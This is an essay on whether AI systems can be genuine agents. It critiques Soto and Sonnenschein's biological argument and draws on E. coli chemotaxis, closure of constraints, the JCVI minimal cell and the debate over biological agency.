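# Can Artificial Systems Be Genuine Agents? Self-Production, Human Evaluators and Human Responsibility

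## The argument that machines cannot be genuine agents

Agency is the capacity to act. In a loose sense almost everything has it, since even a fire acts on the log it burns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* notes that ants building a nest act in a sense that the fire does not, and a long tradition holds that people act in a further sense when they knit a sweater or protest an injustice. Engineers routinely call certain programs "agents", but a genuine agent, in the sense at issue here, has goals of its own, not merely goals that a maker, a user or an onlooker has assigned to it. Whether an artificial system can be an agent of that kind is an open question.

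The biologists Ana Soto and Carlos Sonnenschein conclude in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?* (2025) that machines are unlikely to develop even the simplest form of agency. They work at Tufts University School of Medicine in Boston and at the Centre Cavaillès of the École Normale Supérieure in Paris. Their six-page paper appeared on 21 December 2025 in a special issue of *Organisms: Journal of Biological Sciences* on what AI can learn from biology.

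The argument predates its 2025 publication. Hossaini (2025), in the editorial *Special Issue, “What AI Can Learn from Biology”*, traces the special issue to 2016, when a fellow of RUSI, a London think tank, asked him to consider whether AI might become hostile. His reply, *Modelling the Threat from AI*, located the danger in machines that acquire organism-like agency, whether or not they are highly intelligent, and four biologists wrote responses to it. The think tank's journal published the exchange in November 2019 as *Future Threats*, by De Angelis, Hossaini and colleagues (2019). Soto and Sonnenschein must have revised their text after that, because the 2025 version cites works from 2020 and 2023, but they discuss no particular AI system and their case does not depend on how well any system performs. This is less of a weakness than it may seem, because if they are right, no gain in ability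 would make a machine an agent.

Soto and Sonnenschein write as organicists. Organicism is a materialist view that posits no vital force but holds that each level of an organism has properties that nobody could have predicted from the levels below. Immanuel Kant supplied its central idea in the late eighteenth century: in an organism the parts and the whole produce one another, so causation is circular. Georges Canguilhem, a twentieth-century French philosopher of medicine, added that living things set norms. A body, unlike a planet, can fall ill because some conditions are good for it and others bad. In the 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela named the circular organization autopoiesis, or self-production. In Soto and Sonnenschein's account, molecular biology had meanwhile eliminated talk of goals and norms from biology and reduced the cell to the passive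 recipient of a program. They want to restore that vocabulary.

The argument depends on a few definitions. An agent is a system that does something by itself, according to its own goals or norms, within a specific environment. Minimal agency is the simplest form and requires neither thought nor consciousness; the standard example is a bacterium that swims towards food. Self-production means that a system continuously makes its own components and boundary. Biologists also speak of a closure of constraints, an organization in which each part that channels the system's processes depends on other such parts and helps to sustain others. For example, the heart moves the oxygen that the lungs take in, and the lungs would die without the heart.

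In this literature, a norm is a standard of success. An intrinsic norm follows from what a system needs to keep existing. For example, a mammal's temperature is too low when its organs begin to fail, whether or not anyone is watching. An extrinsic norm comes from someone else, as when a clock counts as slow only because people want to know the time.

### The steps of the argument

Soto and Sonnenschein discuss AI mostly in a page of conclusions. Their argument can be divided into three claims, one of which is about self-production.

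1. A genuine agent acts on its surroundings according to norms of its own.
2. Organisms have such norms because they must constantly keep themselves alive, and what they do to stay alive is inseparable from the particular materials of which they consist.
3. An AI system does not maintain or reproduce itself, and it does not generate its own hardware, which people design.
4. An AI system is therefore unlikely to be a genuine agent.

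Next comes the evaluator claim.

5. Whatever acts towards a goal can fail, so there has to be a standard by which it fails or succeeds.
6. An organism supplies that standard itself, by needing to stay alive. With an AI system, people supply it.
7. The goals that an AI system appears to have are therefore the goals of people.

The human-agency claim builds on both.

8. If the apparent agency of an AI system is really that of the people behind it, then any harm it does is wholly attributable to its designers and users.
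9. The pressing problem is therefore what people do with AI, and governments should regulate its design and use whether or not a machine ever becomes an agent.

Soto and Sonnenschein argue "against the likelihood" of genuine machine agency but do not call it impossible. In their plea for regulation, where they side with the biologists Denis and Raymond Noble, they deliberately leave the question open. Yet they also write that only cells can express minimal agency, and that agency is "inevitably inseparable" from its natural material. Anyone who held both premises without reservation should conclude that machine agency is impossible. The charitable reading is that the premises generalize from the cases biologists know. Every known agent is a cell or consists of cells, which is a decent reason to think a machine agent unlikely.

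The evaluator claim also reads differently in the original. In their conclusions, Soto and Sonnenschein only ask whether an AI system or its creator would evaluate the success of the system's "actions", and call the matter problematic. They answer the question in their abstract, stating that the agency machines seem to show comes from outside and reflects the agency of the people who made them. They give little argument for this answer, so the reconstruction above probably makes the claim look stronger than it does in the text.

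The last claim also has a gap. Even if no AI system is an agent, some of what such systems do may not trace back to anything a person intended or could have foreseen, since many things that are not agents behave in ways nobody planned. And if a machine were an agent, that would not excuse the people responsible for it, just as a dog's agency does not excuse the owner who let it loose. How much of the harm people are responsible for depends on what they knew, controlled and neglected, which the biology of self-production does not determine.

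### Three conditions, and a disagreement about life

The definition of an agent that Soto and Sonnenschein use comes from Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, a paper by three researchers in cognitive science and robotics who wanted a test that anyone could apply to a bacterium, a robot or a simulation. They propose three conditions, which they hold to be jointly necessary and sufficient:

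- Individuality: the system itself, and not an observer, draws the line between what belongs to it and what belongs to its environment.
- Interactional asymmetry: the system is an active source of what passes between it and its environment, and does not merely undergo it.
- Normativity: the system regulates this activity according to norms that arise from its own organization, so that it can succeed or fail by them.

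Each condition excludes a case that the other two would allow or leave unclear. Gas in a container has no identity of its own, because the container holds it together. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease originate inside a clear individual, but no norm of the person's governs them, so they are not actions. A kitten warmed by its mother is an individual, and the contact satisfies its need for warmth, but the mother is doing the warming. A bacterium swimming up a food gradient meets all three conditions.

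The asymmetry condition gave Barandiaran and colleagues the most trouble. They first considered saying that an agent supplies the energy for what it does, and dropped the idea because of gliding birds, which let the wind do nearly all the work. Statistical measures of influence did no better: during the fall itself, someone who dives off a cliff and someone who slips off it are almost the same physical event. Their solution is to look at who changes the terms of the interaction. In symbols,

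dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)
dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)
Δp = H_T(S), with p a part of Q

Here S is the state of the system, E the state of the environment, and Q the set of conditions under which the two affect each other. The first two lines are symmetrical, since system and environment each change under the influence of both. The third line is asymmetrical because the system alters a subset p of the conditions over some stretch of time T. The diver's leg muscles turn a situation governed by solid ground into one governed by gravity, whereas the person who slips does not alter the conditions. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that a modeller often has some choice about what to treat as a condition and what to treat as an ordinary variable, and therefore about where the agency appears.

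Barandiaran and colleagues then ask what sort of organization would produce all three features at once. Their answer is a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other and enables at least one other, so that any of them would run down if cut off. The network also adjusts its interactions with the environment in ways that help to keep it going. A living cell fits this description, but the description deliberately mentions no molecules, because they hold that life is sufficient but not necessary for agency. The processes might instead be patterns of brain activity, loops of sensing and moving, or social habits. For such an agent, the survival of its habits would be at stake, as the survival of its metabolism is for a cell.

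So Soto and Sonnenschein have borrowed a definition from authors who reject the restriction to living cells. This is easy to miss, partly because a standard reference work, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, presents metabolic self-maintenance as a requirement of the 2009 account and infers that artificial systems are incapable of even minimal agency. The sentence it quotes in support makes a different point, about how much work remains before anyone builds an artificial agent.

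Others in the field are divided in the same way. Farnsworth (2018), in *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified*, holds that agency requires both closure and an internal goal, and observes that so far only organisms show both. Tomczyk (2024), in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, contends that an autonomous agent need not be alive. Her examples are groups and people coupled with their devices, which in her view can meet the three conditions without themselves being organisms. These examples are weak evidence about machines, since she grants that the living members ensure that the conditions hold, and she leaves wholly artificial systems for separate treatment. She suggests, however, that an artificial agent, if one ever came about, would function just like an organism without being one.

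Soto and Sonnenschein would reply by appealing to what they call the radical materiality of life. A hammer can be made of steel or stone so long as it drives nails, and software can move from one computer to another, but an organism's functions cannot be separated from its proteins, DNA and membranes. They take this as evidence against functionalism, the view that agency depends on how a system's states work together and not on what it is made of. Their description seems right for cells, but it is an incomplete reason to deny agency to everything else. They treat the closure of constraints as the source of an organism's norms, and that closure is a pattern of dependence among parts. If the pattern generates norms, the materials matter only in so far as no others can carry it. Perhaps no others can, but that would be a finding about chemistry and engineering, and it does not follow from the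 observation that life carries the pattern in proteins.

The philosopher Alvaro Moreno, on whom Soto and Sonnenschein also rely, points out in *On Minimal Autonomous Agency* (2018) that "minimal agent" can mean the simplest agent that anyone has found or the simplest agent that could exist. Soto and Sonnenschein use evidence about the agents that biologists have found to draw a conclusion about what could exist. Moreno thinks that studying organisms is indispensable for the wider question, and he expects it to yield lessons for building agents artificially.

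### What philosophers and engineers mean by an agent

Most philosophers of action use "agent" to mean something capable of intentional action, which is closely tied to acting for a reason. Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson established this conception in the 1950s and 1960s. The standard theory adds that a movement is an intentional action when the right mental states, such as a desire and a belief, cause it in the right way and also make sense of it from the agent's point of view. For example, someone wants light, believes that the switch will provide it, and flips the switch. If this alerts a burglar, the person has also alerted the burglar, though not intentionally. Alerting the burglar still counts as something the person did because the same event was intentional under another description, "flipping the switch".

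On this theory, a being can act if it has the right functional organization, whatever its material or metabolism. The two notions can therefore classify the same cases in nearly opposite ways. Biologists treat the bacterium as the model agent, but on most accounts it has no beliefs or desires, and Davidson restricted such attitudes to creatures with language. Pacherie (2026) notes in *Agency* that philosophers who begin from human intentional action therefore find it hard to say anything positive about simpler kinds. A machine, by contrast, is at least a candidate. Daniel Dennett holds that a system has beliefs and desires whenever ascribing them predicts its behaviour well, and on that view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds no obvious obstacle to intentional agency in artificial systems. Other philosophers require real internal states with the right content, and it is far from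 clear that machines have any.

This limits what Soto and Sonnenschein can claim. Even if no machine can do what a bacterium does, a machine might still act on something like beliefs and desires, unless intentional agency has to grow out of the minimal kind. They appear to assume that it does, since they move from minimal agency to "truly agentive intelligence" without a separate argument. Barandiaran and colleagues assume something similar when they complain that AI researchers aim at rationality or consciousness and take for granted that there is already an agent to have them. The assumption is plausible for animals, whose minds evolved in bodies that were already keeping themselves alive, but whether it holds for anything else is part of the dispute.

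Engineers define "agent" much less strictly. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, whose textbook definition Barandiaran and colleagues quote, count as an agent anything that "can be viewed as" perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors, which includes a thermostat. Some engineering definitions go further. After reviewing many of them in 1996, Stan Franklin and Art Graesser required that an autonomous agent pursue "its own agenda", but they didn't explain what would make an agenda its own. In practice, as Tomczyk describes the usage, the designer specifies the purpose and the system works towards it with some independence. The term "AI agent" is useful in this sense, and no biology is needed to show that such agents exist, but the label doesn't justify inferring that the goals belong to the program.

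### Four ways of depending on others

All three of Soto and Sonnenschein's claims rely on a contrast between organisms, which look after themselves, and machines, which depend on people. But a thing can depend on others in several ways. Others can make it, maintain it by keeping it supplied and in repair, give it its goals, or judge whether it has done well. Within a few sentences, Soto and Sonnenschein move from the engineer who created the artifact, to its inability to maintain itself, to who evaluates it. A human infant depends on others in all four ways, at least to some degree, and is still a genuine agent.

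| Dependence | A human infant | A typical AI system |
|---|---|---|
| A maker | Its parents conceive it, and its mother's body supplies everything it grows from before birth | Engineers design the software, and factories build the chips |
| A maintainer | Caregivers feed it, warm it and keep it from harm | Staff supply electricity and replace failed parts |
| Goals from others | Hunger is its own, but caregivers soon shape much of what it wants and tries to do | Developers choose what to train it for, and users give it tasks |
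| A judge | Parents and doctors decide whether it is feeding and growing as it should | Developers and users decide whether the output is good |

The 2009 account allows for cases like the infant. Barandiaran and colleagues note that their conditions describe fully formed agents, and that an agent may owe its development and survival to a community of others. They also define agency relative to a particular interaction. A kitten being warmed by its mother is not the agent of the warming, but it may well be the agent a minute later when it crawls to the teat. Likewise, a baby is the agent of its sucking and crying but not of being carried. The infant is a problem only for the inference from "it depends on people" to "it is not an agent", and anyone who wants to keep that inference for machines has to say which kind of dependence rules out agency.

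Every organism comes from other organisms, so having a maker cannot be what rules out agency in machines. Soto and Sonnenschein stress this fact, which they call historicity, and use it to distinguish living things from flames, which arise spontaneously. Their objection to engineered artifacts must therefore be about where the goals come from, since an engineer designs an artifact for a purpose, whereas parents do not design a child.

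Maintenance is a better basis for distinguishing organisms from machines. Caregivers feed a baby milk, but the baby's own cells turn it into blood, bone and more cells, which no caregiver could do. When a machine's chip fails, the technician who replaces it does the whole repair. The self-production claim is therefore defensible if it concerns who does the making rather than who delivers the supplies. It still needs a reason why the making matters, and the best available reason is the one about norms. A thing that must keep rebuilding itself or fall apart has something at stake in what happens to it. But if self-production matters because it creates such a stake, then a system with a different kind of stake, such as one based on the self-sustaining habits that Barandiaran and colleagues have in mind, would escape the objection even if it produced none of its own material.

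People also take over goals from one another all the time, and this does not make them any less agents. Barandiaran and colleagues accept that a social norm may originate outside the individual, so long as the individual internalizes it, acts on it, and is affected by succeeding or failing. They draw a practical rule for modellers from this, which is that a system that merely optimizes a function fixed from outside is not a model of agency. The consequences of the system's behaviour must feed back into its own maintenance, so that it benefits or suffers in a way that bears on its continued activity. This is close to the evaluator claim, but Barandiaran and colleagues support it better than Soto and Sonnenschein do, and they reject the restriction to living cells. Their rule also replaces the question of who gave the system its goal with the question of what happens to the system when it fails.

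The presence of an outside evaluator proves very little about whether a system has a standard of its own. A doctor who weighs a baby against a growth chart applies the doctor's standard, but the baby needs food whether or not the doctor is there. The absence of any standard besides the evaluator's would count against a machine. To support their claim about evaluators, Soto and Sonnenschein would have to show that once the developers and users stop caring about the result, no outcome is better or worse for the system itself.

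## Two living cells: a swimming bacterium and a cell with a synthetic genome

The standard minimal agent is a swimming bacterium, usually *Escherichia coli*, which lives in the gut and is about two thousandths of a millimetre long. Biologists understand its search for food in more detail than almost any other behaviour, so it is a good place to look for what Soto and Sonnenschein think cells have and machines lack. The other cell has a genome that people designed and synthesized. It shows that something can have human designers, as machines do, and still produce itself, which machines do not.

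### How *E. coli* climbs a gradient

An *E. coli* cell swims with six to eight flagella, stiff corkscrew-shaped filaments with a rotary motor at the base of each. When the motors turn counterclockwise, the filaments form a bundle and push the cell along a nearly straight line, which biologists call a run. When the motors turn clockwise, the bundle separates and the cell tumbles roughly in place until it points in a new direction. The review *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria* gives a mean of about 1 second for a run and 0.1 seconds for a tumble. *High-throughput 3D tracking of bacteria on a standard phase contrast microscope* (2015), which followed 2,551 cells of the strain first tracked in 1972, reports a typical run of 0.64 seconds and a typical tumble of 0.19 seconds.

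Both durations are roughly exponentially distributed. If τ is the mean run, the probability that a run lasts longer than t is e^(−t/τ), so a cell that has been running for two seconds is no more likely to tumble in the next instant than one that has just set off. Chemotaxis, the movement of cells towards or away from chemicals, works by changing that likelihood. The cell cannot aim. It is too short to compare concentrations at its two ends with any accuracy, each tumble leaves it pointing in a largely random direction, and knocks from water molecules can turn a running cell by as much as 90 degrees in ten seconds. But it can compare the concentration now with the concentration a few seconds ago, and put off the next tumble while things are improving. The comparison works as follows:

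1. Receptor proteins in the membrane bind an attractant, such as the amino acid aspartate.
2. Receptors with nothing bound to them keep an enzyme called CheA active. CheA attaches phosphate to a small protein, CheY, which then diffuses to the motors and makes clockwise rotation, and so a tumble, more likely.
3. When attractant binds, CheA becomes less active within a fraction of a second. Less CheY carries phosphate, and the run continues.
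4. Over the next few seconds another enzyme adds methyl groups to the receptors, which brings CheA back to its usual activity even though the attractant is still there. If the concentration falls, CheA becomes more active and a further enzyme removes the methyl groups.

The last step, called adaptation, returns the tumbling rate to about the same value at any steady concentration, so the cell can respond to changes over a very wide range of concentrations. It also serves as a short memory. The methyl groups reflect the concentration a few seconds ago, the bound attractant reflects the concentration now, and the motors respond to the difference.

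Runs towards food therefore tend to last longer. *Biased reorientation in the chemotaxis of peritrichous bacteria Salmonella enterica serovar Typhimurium* (2021), which studied a related species, cites earlier studies in which runs up the gradient lasted about 1.5 times as long as runs down it. Among the paper's own 23 cells, the difference was slight, and some cells showed none. Even a small bias can move a cell towards food. If a cell made equal numbers of runs straight up and straight down the gradient at constant speed, and the upward runs lasted 1.5 times as long, it would move up the gradient at (1.5 − 1)/(1.5 + 1), or one fifth, of its swimming speed, ignoring time spent tumbling.

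### What the cell makes for itself

Nothing described so far requires the swimmer to be alive. An engineer could in principle build a tiny boat with the same kind of sensor, memory and motor. What the boat would lack is the ability to make its own sensor, memory and motor, and Soto and Sonnenschein describe that ability as a closure of constraints. The theoretical biologist Maël Montévil and the philosopher of biology Matteo Mossio gave this notion an exact form in 2015. Take a process in which A turns into B. Then C is a constraint on the process, over a period τ, if two things hold:

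- The process goes differently with C than without it.
- The features of C that make this difference stay the same throughout τ.

Constraint A depends on constraint B if B constrains a process that produces or renews A, usually over a longer period. A set of constraints is closed if every member depends on at least one other and at least one other depends on it.

An enzyme that helps make fatty acids is a constraint in this sense. The reaction would be far too slow without it, and each round, which takes a fraction of a second, leaves the enzyme unchanged. Over hours, though, enzymes wear out and growth dilutes them, so the cell has to make more. The membrane is another constraint. It stops molecules from drifting away and hardly changes in the time a molecule takes to cross the cell, but the cell needs twice as much of it to divide. The enzyme depends on the membrane because the ingredients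 of new enzymes would otherwise leak out, and the membrane depends on the enzyme because it consists largely of fatty acids. A real cell has hundreds of such constraints, including the ribosomes that assemble its proteins.

The cell does not have to be sealed to meet the definition. It takes in sugar and releases waste and heat, and the sugar is not a constraint because the cell uses it up. The definition also requires nothing beyond chemistry. Each step in the loop from enzyme to membrane and back is an ordinary reaction, although it is unusual for such steps to form a loop. Soto and Sonnenschein, however, quote an earlier paper by Mossio and Moreno that describes closure as "a distinct level of causation, operating in addition to physical laws".

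This loop gives *E. coli* its individuality, the first of the three conditions in the 2009 definition of an agent. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) take a system to meet this condition if it is the product of its own activity, and the bacterium clearly is. It makes and maintains the membrane that marks its boundary, so no observer has to decide where it ends.

Interactional asymmetry requires the cell to change how it and its surroundings affect each other. A drifting cell receives nutrients at whatever rate the water supplies them. When its motors switch, the cell changes where it will be a second later, and so which concentrations will reach its receptors and transport proteins. The water also does a lot to the cell, including turning it off course, but it does not adjust the motors. Soto and Sonnenschein add that an agent must anticipate outcomes while choosing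 among options. *E. coli* does this only in a limited sense. It keeps running because the last few seconds were good, in effect predicting that the next few will be good too, and the engineer's boat could do the same.

The boat would lack normativity. *E. coli* needs a source of energy and carbon because its enzymes and membrane do not last, and swimming helps it find one.

### Does the cell judge its own success?

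Soto and Sonnenschein ask who evaluates the actions of AI systems, and the same question has no obvious answer for *E. coli*. The cell's receptors make it treat some water as better than other water, but they are unreliable guides to food, so it is not clear that they do the evaluating. In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler reported that bacteria swim towards some chemicals they cannot metabolize and ignore others that they metabolize extensively. Some mutants had lost their attraction to a chemical but could still feed on it. According to *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* (Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo, 2010), biologists then generally accepted that chemotaxis in *E. coli* is independent of metabolism. On this view, metabolism builds the swimming apparatus, but how well the cell is nourished at a given moment has no effect on how it swims.

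Suppose a hungry cell climbs a gradient of an attractant it cannot use. Its receptors, memory and motors have all worked perfectly, but the cell will starve if it stays where they have taken it. The receptor's response is a mechanism that can work properly and still not meet the cell's metabolic need, which is what makes the response a success or a failure. In Adler's picture, nothing in the signalling pathway registers that need. The cell has a standard of success but never applies it, because it simply grows or starves.

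This counts against the evaluator claim as Soto and Sonnenschein put it. If the simplest agents don't evaluate their own actions, lacking an inner evaluator cannot disqualify a machine from being an agent. A robot that monitors its own battery comes closer to evaluating itself than Adler's bacterium does. The claim works better if it is about what a system stands to lose. A robot with a flat battery can sit unchanged on a shelf until someone charges it, but a bacterium without food eventually decays.

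Later findings link swimming more closely to what the cell needs. The soil bacterium *Azospirillum brasilense* is not attracted to chemicals that resemble an attractant but that it cannot metabolize, and blocking its metabolism of one attractant stops its attraction to that chemical but not to others. *E. coli* swims towards oxygen only if it can use the oxygen. In one of Adler's examples, glycerol did not attract *E. coli* even though the bacterium metabolizes it extensively, but a later group did observe attraction at similar concentrations. So *E. coli* seems to have one kind of chemotaxis that depends on the state of its metabolism and another that does not.

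Egbert and colleagues asked how simple the dependence could be. Their simulated bacteria move around a two-dimensional area 200 units square and have no receptors at all. The whole metabolism is in essence one reaction:

catalyst + material + energy source → more catalyst + waste

The catalyst decays, so a cell that runs out of either resource loses the catalyst it needs to make more. The probability of tumbling is proportional to the amount of catalyst. A cell therefore swims off in a straight line when it has little catalyst and tumbles in place when it has plenty, which is enough for chemotaxis. The set-up also guarantees that a chemical that adds nothing to the reaction will not attract the cell, because it cannot change the tumbling.

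In this model the condition of the metabolism directly controls the behaviour, which is about as close to self-evaluation as something without a nervous system could come. But Egbert and colleagues acknowledge that the chemotaxis would work even if the catalyst did not produce itself, and that a simpler reaction would have captured much of the same behaviour. An observer therefore could not tell from the cell's swimming whether it was producing itself. Egbert (2013), in *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, found that cells responding only to their metabolism and cells responding only to their surroundings each fail to prolong their lives in certain situations, and that a simple switch between the two responses can combine them effectively. Real bacteria that use both may combine them in a similar way.

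### A cell whose genome people chose

In 2010 researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute (JCVI) in the United States made a bacterium with a synthetic chromosome. *Investigation of Genome Biology by Synthetic Genome Engineering* describes how they assembled a copy of the chromosome of the parasite *Mycoplasma mycoides* inside yeast and transplanted it into a cell of a related species, *Mycoplasma capricolum*, where it took over from the cell's own chromosome. The resulting cell, JCVI-syn1.0, had 901 genes, and the team then set out to remove every gene the cell could live without.

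The first attempt, based on what biologists knew about the genes, did not produce a living cell. The team then turned to trial and error. They used a transposon, a piece of DNA that inserts itself at random places in a genome, to interrupt genes one after another and see which cells survived. After four rounds they had classed 240 genes as essential and 432 as non-essential. Cells could live without the other 229 but often grew badly. The team kept most of those, and according to *Trimming the genomic fat* they also avoided deleting both genes in a pair when the cell needed at least one of them. This gave a viable cell, from which they removed another 42 genes.

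The result, announced in 2016, was JCVI-syn3.0. It has 473 genes on a chromosome of 531,000 base pairs, about half the length of JCVI-syn1.0's, and it divides roughly every three hours, compared with every hour for JCVI-syn1.0. Its makers could not say what 149 of its genes do. They designed the cell in the sense that they chose which parts of an existing organism to keep, but they did not work out from first principles how a cell should run.

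JCVI-syn3.0 lives on a rich broth that supplies sugar and the molecules it cannot make, including amino acids, vitamins, fatty acids, cholesterol and the building blocks of DNA. From these it builds its own enzymes, ribosomes and membrane and copies its own chromosome, as closure requires. Thirty divisions turn one cell into about a billion, so almost none of the descendants contain a single protein molecule from the original *M. capricolum* recipient cell. People chose the genome, but the cell makes its own parts, so having a human designer is compatible with self-production. If JCVI-syn3.0 is a genuine agent, human design does not rule out agency either. Soto and Sonnenschein remark that people design an AI system's hardware, but any argument from this against AI agency has to rest on the fact that the machine does not make that hardware itself.

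An evolution experiment suggests that the cell's goals do not belong to the JCVI, which wanted a simple organism for research. In *Evolution of a minimal cell*, Moger-Reischer, Glass and colleagues (2023) worked with JCVI-syn3B, a version with 493 genes, including 19 non-essential ones that its makers had kept so that it would grow more steadily in culture. They grew populations of this strain and of JCVI-syn1.0 for 2,000 generations, about 300 days, repeatedly moving a sample to fresh medium. In head-to-head competition, the minimal cell was initially 53 per cent less fit than JCVI-syn1.0. By the end it had made up almost all of the deficit, with a relative fitness of 0.998, and had adapted 39 per cent faster than the larger cell.

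One of the 19 extra genes was *ftsZ*, which codes for a protein involved in cell division. In several populations, mutations cut this protein short. Putting such a mutation into the unevolved minimal strain raised its fitness by 14 per cent. The cells did better with a damaged version of a gene that their designers had deliberately kept, so the designers' intentions evidently did not determine what counted as success for the cells.

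This evidence is limited because fitness measures how much a lineage contributes to later generations, and the experimenters set the conditions in which the lineages competed. The theory of intrinsic norms is about what a single cell needs, such as sugar, rather than how fast it grows. But nobody had to assign the cell its need for sugar, and that need does not depend on the institute staying open.

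It is harder to say whether the minimal cell meets the asymmetry condition, because it has no flagella and cannot swim. Soto and Sonnenschein's example of asymmetry is feeding, in which an organism imposes its norms on something else, and the cell easily passes by that standard. It would probably also pass the test in Virenque and Mossio's *What is Agency?* (2023), which requires only that a system's own organization make its behaviour possible and that the behaviour help maintain that organization. The 2009 definition is stricter, because it requires the system to alter the terms of the exchange. A cell would do this if it made more transport proteins when it ran short of sugar, but not if its existing proteins merely let in more sugar when there was more outside. The minimal cell probably has little regulation of this kind, because it has been stripped of nearly everything it can do without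 in a rich broth. But it has to keep pumping ions across its membrane, because it has no rigid wall to stop it from swelling and bursting. It probably passes, but only just. Anyone who holds, as Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde do, that being alive is sufficient for agency has to count such pumping as action.

### Descent, and cells without ancestors

Soto and Sonnenschein also require historicity, or descent from earlier organisms. JCVI-syn3.0 meets this requirement in two ways. Its chromosome is a shortened copy of one that evolved in *M. mycoides*, and its first membrane and ribosomes came from a living *M. capricolum* cell.

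They also use the word for the idea that evolution creates new possibilities as it proceeds, so that a rerun of the history of life would turn out very differently. A physicist, by contrast, can usually list in advance all the states a system might take. The evidence from the minimal cell is mixed. The two strains accumulated mutations in different sets of their shared genes, so their starting points mattered. Yet *ftsZ* mutated repeatedly in separate populations, which is more repetition than one might expect if evolution never took the same course twice. Ten months in laboratory broth is too short to settle whether the history of life would repeat itself.

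A cell built from scratch would be a harder test of the requirement. Chemists would assemble it from molecules without putting them into a living cell at any stage. Allen Liu, who works on artificial cells, presents them in *Evo-Inspired Engineering of Radical Phenotypes and Emergent Traits* (2025) as a platform for studying evolution, but he lists which components a cell needs to function as an open question. By 2025 laboratories had made lipid bubbles that produce proteins from DNA and had reproduced other cell functions separately, but they had not combined these into a system that feeds, grows and divides without further help. The JCVI's method avoids this problem by starting with a cell that already works.

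If someone did succeed, a strict reading of historicity would deny that the new cell was an agent, even if it matched a natural bacterium molecule for molecule. Yet its daughters would qualify, because their parent would be an organism. A condition that separates the daughters from a parent just like them can hardly depend on how they act. The first cells on Earth raise the same difficulty, since they had no cells for ancestors. It seems better to treat historicity as a fact about all known organisms, and perhaps as an explanation of how anything so intricate came to exist. A machine's lack of living ancestors is then not a separate objection to its agency. If it is not an agent, the reason must lie in what it does or fails to do now.

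### How much outside help a cell may have

The minimal cell gets much of what it needs from its broth, and some organisms get even more from other organisms. In the wild, *M. mycoides* is an obligate parasite, meaning it cannot live without a host. Certain bacteria that live permanently inside the cells of other organisms have fewer than 200 protein-coding genes, as Moger-Reischer and colleagues note, which is less than half the number the minimal cell needs. Viruses are the most dependent. Soto and Sonnenschein exclude them from agency because a virus, although it replicates inside a host, has no organization of its own that can produce active behaviour.

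The definition of closure suggests that outside help is harmless when it supplies materials, since constraints work on materials, but becomes a problem when it supplies the constraints themselves.

| System | What it takes in | What it makes | Closure of constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* in a simple medium | Sugar and mineral salts | All its amino acids, lipids and working parts | Yes |
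| JCVI-syn3.0 | Sugar, amino acids, vitamins, fatty acids, cholesterol and other ingredients | Its enzymes, ribosomes and membrane | Yes |
| A bacterium confined to its host's cells | Ingredients, and possibly finished proteins | Some or most of its working parts | Incomplete if the host's proteins do essential work |
| A virus particle | Nothing until it infects a cell | Nothing, since the infected cell makes new particles | No |

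A virus contains instructions and sometimes a few enzymes, but the host's ribosomes carry out those instructions. One could identify the virus with the whole infected cell, which does produce itself for as long as it lasts, but the candidate for agency would then again be a cell.

The bacteria with very few genes are the difficult case. If a host supplies such a bacterium with essential proteins as well as nutrients, the loop of constraints runs through both organisms, and the bacterium does not close it alone. Soto and Sonnenschein write that only cells can express minimal agency, but they don't say whether every cell does. They could count this bacterium as part of a larger agent, much as a liver cell is part of an animal, or they could accept that agency comes in degrees. Either answer matters for machines, because a robot that made most of its own parts but bought its chips would be in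 a similar position. A rule that counted one as an agent but not the other would need some further reason.

### Whether organisms are agents at all

This all assumes that *E. coli* is an agent. In *Biological agency*, published in the *Journal of Evolutionary Biology*, DiFrisco and Gawne (2025) deny that it is useful to call any organism without a complex nervous system an agent. They do not dispute that bacteria behave as if they had goals, but they think natural selection completely explains this. Cells that swam towards food left more descendants, so today's cells swim towards food, and biochemistry explains how. They argue that selection and biochemistry therefore leave nothing for agency to explain. Saying that a wound heals because the organism has agency and healing is its goal would be false, and it would not help anyone predict when healing will go wrong.

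DiFrisco and Gawne make two further arguments that apply to *E. coli*. First, observers can attribute almost any goal to a system that cannot report what it wants. Animals reliably tend towards death and tend to stay close to the ground, but nobody counts either as a goal. Second, apparent choices are common in inanimate matter. When *E. coli* runs out of glucose and finds lactose, it switches on the genes for digesting lactose. A layer of heated liquid also switches between stable patterns of flow. They prefer to describe both as systems with more than one stable state, rather than call the bacterium's switch a decision.

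The science writer Philip Ball defends biological agency in *A response to ‘Biological agency’*, a manuscript on his website. He argues that the critics mistake the name of a phenomenon for a rival explanation. Nobody objects to the word "photosynthesis" on the grounds that the same events can be described as light striking molecules and electrons moving between them. He adds that natural selection explains why goal-directed behaviour exists, as it explains why eyes exist, but not how either works. A hare's evolved tendency to flee from foxes does not determine whether it will turn left or right. Ball grants that some writers have claimed too much for agency. His earlier survey for the Templeton Foundation (2023) also treats agency as a real biological phenomenon that needs no influence from outside physics.

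One of Ball's examples is less convincing. He describes a phage, a virus that infects bacteria, as pursuing its prey with a goal, much as a fox pursues a hare. But a phage has no motor. It drifts until it bumps into a bacterium it can attach to, so it does not regulate the encounter, and Soto and Sonnenschein have the stronger argument here. The white blood cell chasing a bacterium in Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026) is a better example of goal-directed pursuit, because a white blood cell steers.

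The critique mainly targeted a 2022 paper by Sonia Sultan, Armin Moczek and Denis Walsh, who argued that an agency-based perspective could fill gaps left by gene-centred research. Sultan told Quanta Magazine that DiFrisco and Gawne had misunderstood the proposal. She regards it as testable and says it involves no conscious desire or intention. Samir Okasha, a philosopher of biology, is closer to the critics. He suspects that "agency" is often a fancy synonym for plasticity, organisms' long-familiar ability to respond differently in different circumstances.

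DiFrisco and Gawne criticize the tradition behind Soto and Sonnenschein less severely. They accept that the parts of a cell depend on one another and together maintain it. They discuss the theories built on this fact separately, and object only that these theories don't need the word "agency". Closure also partly answers their worry about arbitrary goals. On this account, finding food is a goal because an animal's constraints would fail without it. Staying close to the ground is not a goal because it does nothing to renew those constraints, and neither is death, which ends them.

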